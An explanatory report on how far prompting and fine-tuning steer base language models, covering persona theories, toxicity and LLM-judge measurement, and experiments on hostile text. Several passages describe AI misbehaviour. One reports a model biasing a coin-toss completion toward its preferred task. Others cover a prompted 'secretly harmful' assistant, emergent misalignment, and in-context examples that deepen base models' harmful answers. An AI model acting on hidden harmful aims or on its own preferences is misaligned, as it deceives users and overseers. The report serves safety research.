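# How controllable are base language models' outputs through prompting and fine-tuning?

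## What is a base language model, and what does controlling its output mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. A common word is usually one token, a rare word splits into several, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers train the network on trillions of tokens from books, web pages, code and forum threads, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This process is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model.

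Few people have used a base language model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models, and their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow requests and refuse some of them. What a base model writes depends heavily on the text someone gives it to continue, so it is easy to influence but rather hard to keep to any one way of writing.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

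At each step the model produces only a table of probabilities. To get text, a program draws one token at random from the table, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. This is sampling. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor in a text's probability is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A setting called temperature affects how the program chooses each token. At temperature 1 it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely token. Running the same prompt twice at temperature 1 usually gives two different texts, so any statement about what a model writes has to be about how often it writes it.

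Given the prompt "What is the boiling point of water?", a base model may continue with related but unhelpful text, as a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning illustrates. It often continues with more questions of the same kind, a behavior that *Instruction tuning and RLHF*, a set of course notes from Aalto University, describes in early models. On the web, a bare question about boiling points often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question, so "What is the freezing point of water?" is a good prediction even though it is useless as a reply. Without any change to the model's weights, adding "Answer:" to the end of the prompt makes a temperature the likely continuation, because that is what follows in documents with that format.

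The model may well have learned the fact that the user wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It begins correctly with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the day of the week 2009 began on. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

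### From pretraining to a product

The Allen Institute has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example of the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors for the version with 32 billion weights. Turning the resulting model into a reasoning assistant took about nine more days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

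Those nine days covered several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets example requests with good answers and learns to predict the answers token by token, much as in pretraining. Lambert credits this stage mainly with format, because after it the model responds to a question with an answer. In preference training, people or another model compare two whole answers to the same request, and the training makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. Lambert attributes style and tone to this stage. It also suits discouraging harmful answers, since imitation alone never shows a model what to avoid. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. A model trained on example answers and preferences in this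 way is usually called an instruction-tuned model.

Lambert thinks all this later training mostly draws out ability the base model already had. One piece of evidence is that the average benchmark score of OLMoE Instruct, a small model, rose from 35 to 48 when the institute redid only the later training. This suggests he is right, but a rise of this size could also come from learning something new.

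A deployed system also has parts outside the weights: a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's message), filters on inputs and outputs, tools, and monitoring. When a chatbot declines to write an insult, the refusal may come from training, the system prompt or a filter, and the user usually cannot tell which.

The simple definition of a base model has also become less accurate. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, and Lambert says in lecture slides that base models are becoming more flexible through midtraining and better data. A recent base model may have been trained on many requests with helpful answers, so an experiment on it doesn't quite test a predictor of ordinary text. Companies also don't always release the base model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no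 public base version. Researchers who want to see what later training changes therefore tend to use model families with both the base and later versions available. *Represented but misread* (2026), for instance, follows OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B from the base model through each later stage.

The two usual ways to change what a base model writes are prompting and fine-tuning. The prompt is the text that the model continues or answers, and changing it does not change the model's weights. It can be an instruction, the opening of a document, or a set of in-context examples, which show the wanted behaviour for the model to imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. A programmer's blog post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part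 24* (2025), uses a much shorter prompt on a base model with only 0.6 billion weights. The prompt is just an introduction to a transcript of a conversation with a helpful bot.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the prompt is gone. The supervised stage above is fine-tuning, and so is downloading a finished model and training it on a few hundred examples of one's own.

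### One model, many writers

The usual explanation for why a line about a helpful bot affects a model's output starts with the training data. Many people wrote it, and knowing what sort of person is writing makes the next word easier to predict. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes two arguments from this literature. Andreas (2022) argued that language models learn to model the agents behind the text, and that a prompt conditions the model on one of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argued that a model in conversation is in effect playing a role that the prompt specifies.

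Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what a prompt does by imagining a model trained only on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. The text isn't labeled by source, so the model has only the text so far to go on. Its prediction is an average over the two sources, weighted by how probable that text makes each one. By writing a few sentences in the style of Reddit, the person writing the prompt can shift the weighting towards Reddit, so that the model continues in that style.

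The forum essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives the example of a model trained on the writings of rude, impulsive Larry, polite Bob, and honest Alice. The model becomes good at predicting all three. Fine-tuning it on courteous answers then makes Larry's sentences less likely, but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, named this family of ideas the persona selection model. In their account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users mostly interact with that character.

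Some of the evidence comes from prompting a finished chat model without the formatting that marks a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" this way, the model continued the line as if it were a field in a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might have done. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from inside models. It extracts patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits from early pretraining checkpoints, and finds that they still steer the same traits in the fully trained model. Later training adjusts their strength, and most of the suppression happens in the preference stage.

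Further training changes the effects of personas unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares these effects before and after such training, and finds that the average effect afterward is between 0.76 and 4.96 times the base model's. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning amplified the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences tied to gender shrank in all three tasks.

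Marks and colleagues also report a result that fits badly with pure selection, in which the Assistant's training affected text that was supposed to be the user's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants, the underlying base model typically gave the two sides nearly even odds.

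In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite findings just as well. If training on insecure code had not made models hostile elsewhere, the commenter argued, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless, and counted the result as a success for the theory. One of the post's authors replied that the code in that experiment looked malicious, not careless, and that the result had changed people's minds at the time. That seems a fair defence of the one example, but it does not meet the commenter's larger request for surprising predictions made in advance.

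Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested something close to one. If later training selects a writer that the base model already knew, the base model ought to be able to tell which hidden writer produced a text. Amram told an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model that it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, and so should act helpfully and honestly. It then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about too much change from a cashier, and a filter removed any answer that looked in the least suspicious. The Olmo 3 base model scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description:

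log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

Summed over 30 answers, this difference separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Amram asked directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36. The method could not tell a secretly harmful assistant from a secretly friendly one when the answers were sequences of numbers instead of prose (0.52). Still, these results are good evidence that a base model's probabilities track who is writing, including through cues that a reader would miss. They are much weaker evidence on whether later training only selects.

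The critics have a stronger case here. The forum essay with Larry in it argues that heavy reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, whether or not a human-like character would do it, and cites as evidence that models' written reasoning can become less readable under such training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that much long reasoning consists of proposing an answer, writing "wait", trying another and choosing between them, which has little to do with anyone's character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It seems to them that it did not become a worse guide during 2025, when later training grew substantially, but they say it could. This dispute is about heavily trained assistants and mostly does not affect the many-writers view of base models.

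### Four meanings of "controllable"

People use the word in at least four senses, and they often quote a result about one as though it settled another.

A theorist may call a model's output controllable if it is reachable, meaning that some allowed prompt can make the model produce it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, cite a theorem of this sort by Wolf and colleagues: if a model weighs evidence as the Wikipedia and Reddit example assumes, then for any behaviour it already shows, some prompt amplifies it. Miehling and colleagues point out that the theorem does not provide a way to find that prompt.

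Someone building a product is more likely to care how often an output appears. Miehling and colleagues define prompt steerability in a similar way, as the extent to which prompting can move a model away from its baseline. They put statements of principle, such as ones about being thorough or haphazard, into the system prompt, then asked yes-or-no questions to measure how far the answers moved. Many models of 2024 could be steered only over a limited range, partly because their baselines were already near one end and partly because they moved more readily in one direction than the other. A model that is already very agreeable cannot become much more so, and a small shift in that direction doesn't show that it resists prompting.

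Preventing an output is harder than making it rare, because a developer has to stop it under every allowed prompt, while an attacker needs only one that works. Even a low rate produces many such outputs when a model is used heavily. A model that gives one hostile answer in 10,000 will give about a hundred in a million.

Another standard is whether control holds when someone tries to undo it. A prompt that asks for courtesy may work until a user pastes in three pages of abuse for the model to continue. Castillo and colleagues test this with an adversary who controls the model's input and tries to undo the steering. They attribute the weakness partly to timing, since developers leave control to the last 1% of training tokens or later, and partly to instructions and ordinary text reaching the model through the same channel. On the many-writers view, a base model should do well by the first two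 standards and badly by the other two, because it adopts a manner that fits the text, and different text can change it.

### Why hostile text is the usual test

Hostile text is output that insults, threatens or demeans people, or advocates harming them. Researchers often use it to study steering, partly because a base model has already learned to write it from the internet, which contains a lot of harmful content according to *Training Pipeline*, a set of Calvin University lecture slides. It is also easy to measure, since most readers can recognize an insult and automatic classifiers can score thousands of samples in one sitting. Product developers do not want their models to produce it. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* reproduces a stock system prompt that forbids "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Because pretraining teaches models to write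 hostile text and later training discourages it, experimenters can measure steering in both directions.

This is still a narrow test. Insulting someone takes no expertise, so a prompt that gets a base model to do it has changed only the model's manner. Dangerous advice, the other main kind of harmful text, is dangerous only if the model can also supply the relevant facts. Eliciting insults is therefore weak evidence about whether a prompt can elicit dangerous advice.

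## How is control over output measured?

To measure how often a model writes hostile text, researchers sample many continuations and usually score them with software. For most of the past decade, that software was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or abusive. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

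### Repeated samples and the worst of 25

The two standard measures of toxicity come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The study gave models the first halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

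Both measures depend on how many samples the experimenter draws. If each continuation independently has a probability p of being toxic, then among n continuations

P(at least one toxic) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Toxic share of samples | 1 sample | 10 samples | 25 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.5 over 25 continuations per prompt would mean that about 2.7% of outputs are toxic. Real prompts differ, so the true share can be higher, since a prompt that produces 20 toxic continuations counts the same as a prompt that produces one. Two studies that drew different numbers of samples can report very different figures for the same model. With no prompt at all, GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over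 100. Sample sizes can also differ within a study. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for one very slow steering method and 25 for the others, which by itself would make the slow method look better.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Gehman and colleagues agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The classifier's errors matter more because they are not random. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues collect later evidence that the classifier also wrongly flags African-American English and slurs that members of a group use about themselves, and that it misses hatred that contains no obvious slur. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

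These errors can make a steering method look more effective than it is. A model that stops mentioning gay people will get lower toxicity scores without being any more polite. Some developers have also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so they cannot use the grades to find out what the filter wrongly removed.

The meaning of a score of 0.7 is also unclear. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any ordinary collection of text. The objection seems right. Suppose that only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, and that toxic and harmless outputs otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. The odds of 7 to 3 implied by the score must then be multiplied by the 1 to 19 odds that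 an output is toxic, which gives a probability of about 11% rather than 70%.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without clearly announcing each change. When other researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in a well-known benchmark changed their ranking. Toxicity scores from different dates may therefore differ even if the models behave identically.

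Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it, but they won't be able to score new outputs on the old scale. Of the alternatives Hartmann and colleagues consider, Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses the same concept of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did.

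### Language models as judges

Many recent studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against a written standard. A judge can take the question into account and detect problems that a toxicity classifier would miss, such as dangerous advice in a friendly tone.

The most common procedure comes from Betley and colleagues, who devised it for models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the steps. GPT-4o acts as the judge and grades each answer twice, once for alignment with human values, on a scale from 0 to 100, and once for coherence. When grading alignment, it can also label an answer as a refusal or unrelated code. The experimenters discard refusals, unrelated code and answers with a coherence score below 50, then count the remaining answers with an alignment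 score below 30 as misaligned.

The coherence check is there because fine-tuning can damage a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) keeps it so that degenerate text does not count as misaligned and inflate the misalignment rate. The judge's instructions, which Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Position*, allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence.

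Discarding some answers changes the rate a study reports, because it shrinks the denominator. Suppose a model refuses 60 requests out of 100, answers 30 harmlessly and answers 10 with abuse. Its rate of abusive answers is 10% if refusals count as good answers and 25% if the experimenters discard them. Both figures are correct, but comparing a study that counts refusals with one that discards them is misleading.

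The exact cutoff matters because judge models often give round-number scores. Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of answers and got a misalignment rate of 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.00% if it did not. They then averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This average is rarely exactly 30, and the rate was 32.71% under either rule. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini also had a large effect, raising the rate on another set of answers from 3.72% to 8.02%.

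Comparisons within a study are much more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cutoffs between 20 and 40 to about 509,000 graded answers, and at every cutoff more than 96% of its 75 training runs had an effect in the same direction. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), alignment scores given by GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna had a correlation of 0.95. Agreement was weaker in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where scores from GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rank correlation of 0.60. GPT-4.1 mini put 81% of its scores at the two ends of the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 put 39% there. A finding that one model is worse than another is therefore fairly trustworthy if both were tested with the same judge and questions, but a misalignment rate reported alone, such as 8%, is not very informative.

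Comparisons need to use the same questions because an effect can appear on one set and not on another. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and saw a large rise in harmful answers to eight innocent questions, but no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests. A single rate can also hide which behaviour changed, so in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) score eight behaviours separately.

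### How far a prompt moves a model

A rate describes one model under one prompt. To measure steering, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the attempt to steer it. The prompt steerability indices of Miehling and colleagues, whose yes-or-no questions about character traits came up earlier, do this for each trait in both directions. The model's answers without steering give a baseline between the two extremes, where every answer would show the trait or none would. The index for steering upward is

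(distance from baseline to top − distance from steered position to top) ÷ distance from bottom to top

The original index uses distances between probability distributions, but single numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a model starts at 0.8 on agreeableness. A prompt meant to raise the score has an index of 0.1 if it moves the score to 0.9, and a prompt meant to lower it has an index of 0.5 if it moves the score to 0.3. If an attempt to make the model more agreeable makes it less so, the index is negative.

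With a single sentence of steering, Llama 3 8B Instruct moved 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward on average, while IBM's Granite 7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. Llama's smaller upward figure partly reflects its starting point. Because it fell by 0.56, it had at most 0.44 of room to rise, and it used at least half of that. The index accounts for where a model starts but divides by the whole range rather than the room left. Domingues and colleagues divide by the room left when they measure how much fine-tuning raises a harmful behaviour, which makes a fairer comparison between models with different starting points.

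More steering sentences usually moved the models further, but Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved back. Miehling and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no answers may poorly predict what a model writes freely. Grading free text would avoid this problem but would introduce the grader's biases.

### Misses and side effects

The steerability indices measure one trait at a time, so they cannot show whether prompting a model to be courteous also makes it long-winded. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel et al., AAAI 2026) measures several properties together. Models are asked to rewrite a text, for example to make it harder to read and slightly longer, and fixed formulas score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. The original text, the request and the result each become a point in a four-dimensional space.

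Steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the result. It has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects and is the error perpendicular to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

For example, a user might ask a model to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and leave its formality at 0.5. If the model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8, the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, so the model made most of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71, because the text also became much more formal.

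The models in the study behaved similarly. Over 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a target at random, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change but had nearly as many side effects. When the model made texts harder, they also became more formal, even if the request didn't ask for that. It did worse on requests that went against this tendency, with an error of 0.535 for harder and less formal text, for example, compared with 0.404 for harder and more formal text.

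Chang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** More detailed instructions, without the usual warning to change nothing else, cut the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt they tried.
- **Best-of-N sampling.** Here the model makes N attempts and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the same small model reached 0.404, better than GPT-4.1 managed in one (0.429). Doubling the number of attempts never lowered the error by more than 0.031, so further gains soon became expensive.
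- **Reinforcement learning.** In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, training the small model to reduce steering error brought the mean from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 it had reached with the best of 128 attempts. Mean orthogonality hardly changed, going from 0.147 to 0.160.

The orthogonality figures are slightly biased against the trained model, because before training it copied the original text in 13.2% of cases. Copying has no side effects but is useless, and the model stopped doing it after training. The success of best-of-N sampling also shows that the model could already produce good rewrites but rarely did. The study covers only properties that a formula can measure, so it does not show whether steering toward or away from hostility has equally large side effects.

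### Why a zero should count as a zero

Several benchmarks combine scores into one number. An ordinary average is a bad way to do this because a reply can fail completely on one measure and still get a middling score. For example, a model steered to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge might reply with the word "bridge" two hundred times. That reply deserves full marks for the concept and none for fluency, so it would average half marks.

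Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have a judge give each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, use the same three scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Both combine them with a harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of 4, 3 and 2 is 3 ÷ (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2), or about 2.8, slightly below their ordinary average of 3. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 2.7, but experimenters set their harmonic mean to 0 because the formula would divide by zero. A method that produces gibberish therefore cannot raise its overall score by mentioning the concept more often.

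A combined score for instruction-following and fluency works only if the experimenter combines the scores for each reply before averaging over replies. If one fluent reply ignores the instruction and one garbled reply follows it, averaging each score first makes the pair look mediocre, although both replies are failures. Castillo and colleagues therefore combine the two scores reply by reply. The choice of how strongly to steer can also bias the result. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports the best combined score over all the strengths tested, which favours lucky results. Wu and colleagues instead choose the strength on half of their instructions and report the score on the other half.

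### Questions written for chat models

Most of these tests assume that the model will answer a question, but a base model may continue with more questions. A judge would then give it a low score for instruction-following, and a score of zero would make the harmonic mean zero however well the steering worked. Under the two-grade procedure, the experimenters might discard most of its output as incoherent and base the misalignment rate on the few samples that looked like answers, so a low rate would not mean that the model was safe.

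Researchers have to change the test for base models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) omits the instruction score and keeps the concept and fluency scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has the model continue an opening passage, and its judge grades only the continuation's quality, using the opening as context. The half-sentence prompts of Gehman and colleagues also suit base models because the model only has to continue the text. Even then, a classifier that receives only the continuation will score a convincing threat as toxic, even if the model was continuing a crime novel and the threat was a good prediction.

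An experimenter can instead put the question inside a helpful-assistant transcript, but the result then depends partly on how the transcript is written.

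## How far can a prompt steer a base model toward or away from hostile text?

A base model will write hostile text without any encouragement. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-3 and several older base models only a start-of-text marker, and for every model, the most toxic of 100 samples scored above 0.5 for toxicity on average. A prompt can make hostile text much more common or fairly rare. The most detailed experiments on prompting are from 2020 to 2024, so the models they tested are now old and weak.

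### Hostile text without steering

To build *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, with an average length of about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts scored as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic.

When GPT-3 generated 25 continuations of each opening, at least one was toxic for 87% of toxic openings and 50% of harmless ones. The other models' rates were within 10 percentage points of GPT-3's in both cases. If all openings of a kind were equally risky, GPT-3's rates would correspond to only about 8% of individual continuations being toxic after toxic openings and 3% after harmless ones.

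One of the models, CTRL, was trained on text that began with a label for its source, so a user can request text in the style of Wikipedia. When given only the Wikipedia label, CTRL produced much less toxic output than the other models. Most of that advantage disappeared when it also had half a sentence to continue, apparently because half a sentence is better evidence than a label of what sort of text comes next. After harmless openings, its toxicity probability was 0.44 with the Wikipedia label and 0.50 with a label for web links.

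Newer base models also continue toxic prompts with toxic text. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did so, sometimes with a probability above 98%. Ordinary prompts seem less likely to produce toxic text than they were with older models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* 100 times each on an OLMo model, and only 0.6% of the responses were toxic. At that rate, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 samples would be at most 14%. But the study used a different classifier from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which may account for some of the improvement.

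Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Toxicity probability, harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| "Non-toxic" label in the prompt, after training on labelled text | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| List of banned words | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Higher probabilities for harmless words | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
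| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. This is slow, so only 10 continuations were drawn per opening. With 25, PPLM's toxicity probability after toxic openings could have been as high as 1 − 0.51^2.5, or 0.81, so the table doesn't establish that it beats further training on clean text. The label, which is the closest of these methods to a prompt, hardly helped.

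None of the detoxification methods was reliable. For 327 openings, every model, detoxified or not, wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these openings were already toxic. The non-toxic ones often ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". The quotation marks fit the many-writers view, because a quotation introduces a new speaker, who may well be ruder than the narrator.

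### Steering toward hostile text

In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters. Training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. The model responded to most prompts with convincingly radical text. However, everything it wrote had the tone and grammar of a manifesto, and changing its ideology would have been difficult.

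A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that a few short samples in the prompt were enough to steer GPT-3 toward extremist text. When asked plain questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, GPT-3 gave mostly neutral answers, for example that there was no evidence that the anonymous "QAnon" was a military intelligence official. When the prompt also included three sample questions with a believer's answers, it answered the original questions as a believer would. With other prompts, it imitated threads from an extremist forum and produced hostile text in Russian from English instructions.

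McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they did not measure how often GPT-3 followed a prompt. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller model, so the hours saved are partly due to the better model and not just to prompting.

Wang, Chen, and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, ran a more careful test of the assumption that base models are hard to misuse because they are bad at following instructions. They gave five base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 240 harmful questions in eight categories such as fraud, malware, and hate speech. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance (how well it obeyed the request), clarity, factual accuracy, depth, and detail.

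Llama 2 7B averaged 3.05 over the five qualities when given a bare question and 4.30 when given in-context examples of harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of the model on a small harmful dataset, and it averaged 3.93. The prompted base model also scored higher in the other four comparisons. Across all five, averages ranged from 3.80 to 4.30 for the prompted base models and from 2.96 to 3.93 for the fine-tuned chat models. Results were similar in Chinese, German and French, with average scores above 3.

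This is good evidence that a prompt can do about as much as light fine-tuning. It doesn't show that prompting is stronger, because the fine-tuned models received only the bare question and might also have improved with examples. Llama 2 7B's grade of 4.70 for factual accuracy came from GPT-4, and no one checked whether the advice would work.

On bare questions, Llama 2 7B scored 3.93 for relevance, so it usually addressed the harmful request, but only 2.01 for depth and 2.18 for detail. The examples mostly improved the quality of the answers, raising depth to 3.93 and detail to 3.52, while relevance rose by only about half a point, to 4.44.

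This happens because base models are trained neither to refuse nor to answer well. Even when a base model answers a bare question instead of adding more questions, it may say it doesn't know, or give a brief answer and stop. Marking the place for an answer, as Wang and colleagues did, makes an answer likely, but a short one fits the format as well as a long one. Examples give the model a length and level of detail to match.

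Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models also give shallow answers to innocent questions. On 800 ordinary requests, Llama 2 7B scored 2.69 out of 5 for depth with a simple question-and-answer format, and 3.88 with a prompt containing three good sample answers. Shallow answers to harmful questions are therefore not a sign of caution, and they are an unreliable safeguard because better prompts can make them deeper.

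### Steering away from hostile text

Base models can write hostile text, and larger ones can also recognize some of it. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) asked models whether a text contained threats, profanity or other unwanted content, and compared their answers with Perspective API's labels. The largest version of GPT-2 agreed with the labels 72.7% of the time on average, while the smallest did no better than chance.

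Self-debiasing uses this ability while the model is writing. At each step a program runs the model twice, once on the text so far and once on the same text after a sentence announcing that what follows is, for instance, rude or threatening. Words that become more probable after the announcement are likely to be the hostile ones. For each word w, the program computes

Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | announcement, text)

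If Δ(w) is negative, the program multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ(w)), where λ sets the strength. It doesn't apply this factor to other words. It then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.30 after the announcement, so Δ is −0.20. With λ at 10, the program multiplies 0.10 by e^−2, which gives about 0.014. With λ at 100, the formula would reduce the probability almost to zero, but Schick and colleagues never multiply by less than 0.01, so the word keeps a probability of 0.001. The formula uses the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio, so it barely affects rare words. If the announcement raises a slur's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the slur becomes ten times as probable, but even with λ at 100 it loses only about 9% of its ordinary probability.

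Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on 1,225 openings that had led all of the unmodified models in *RealToxicityPrompts* to write toxic text. The largest GPT-2 wrote one continuation for each opening, and 61.1% of them were toxic. Self-debiasing reduced this to 45.7% with λ at 10 and 29.5% with λ at 100. The stronger setting also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 21.4. People who rated continuations of 100 openings did not notice any loss of quality. They judged 39.0% toxic without self-debiasing and 19.7% with it. Perspective API classified 69% and 31% of the same texts as toxic, so the rate fell by about half on both measures.

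Schick and colleagues thought the simpler approach of asking for text that is not hostile would work badly, partly because models of the time often handled negation poorly. They also argued that people rarely announce that a text is not racist unless it has something to do with race. After such an announcement, a good text predictor should therefore assign more probability to passages that someone might take for racist and less to remarks about the weather. Self-debiasing avoids this problem because its announcement about the text affects only which words the program suppresses. However, it needs access to the model's probabilities, so someone who can only type a prompt cannot use it.

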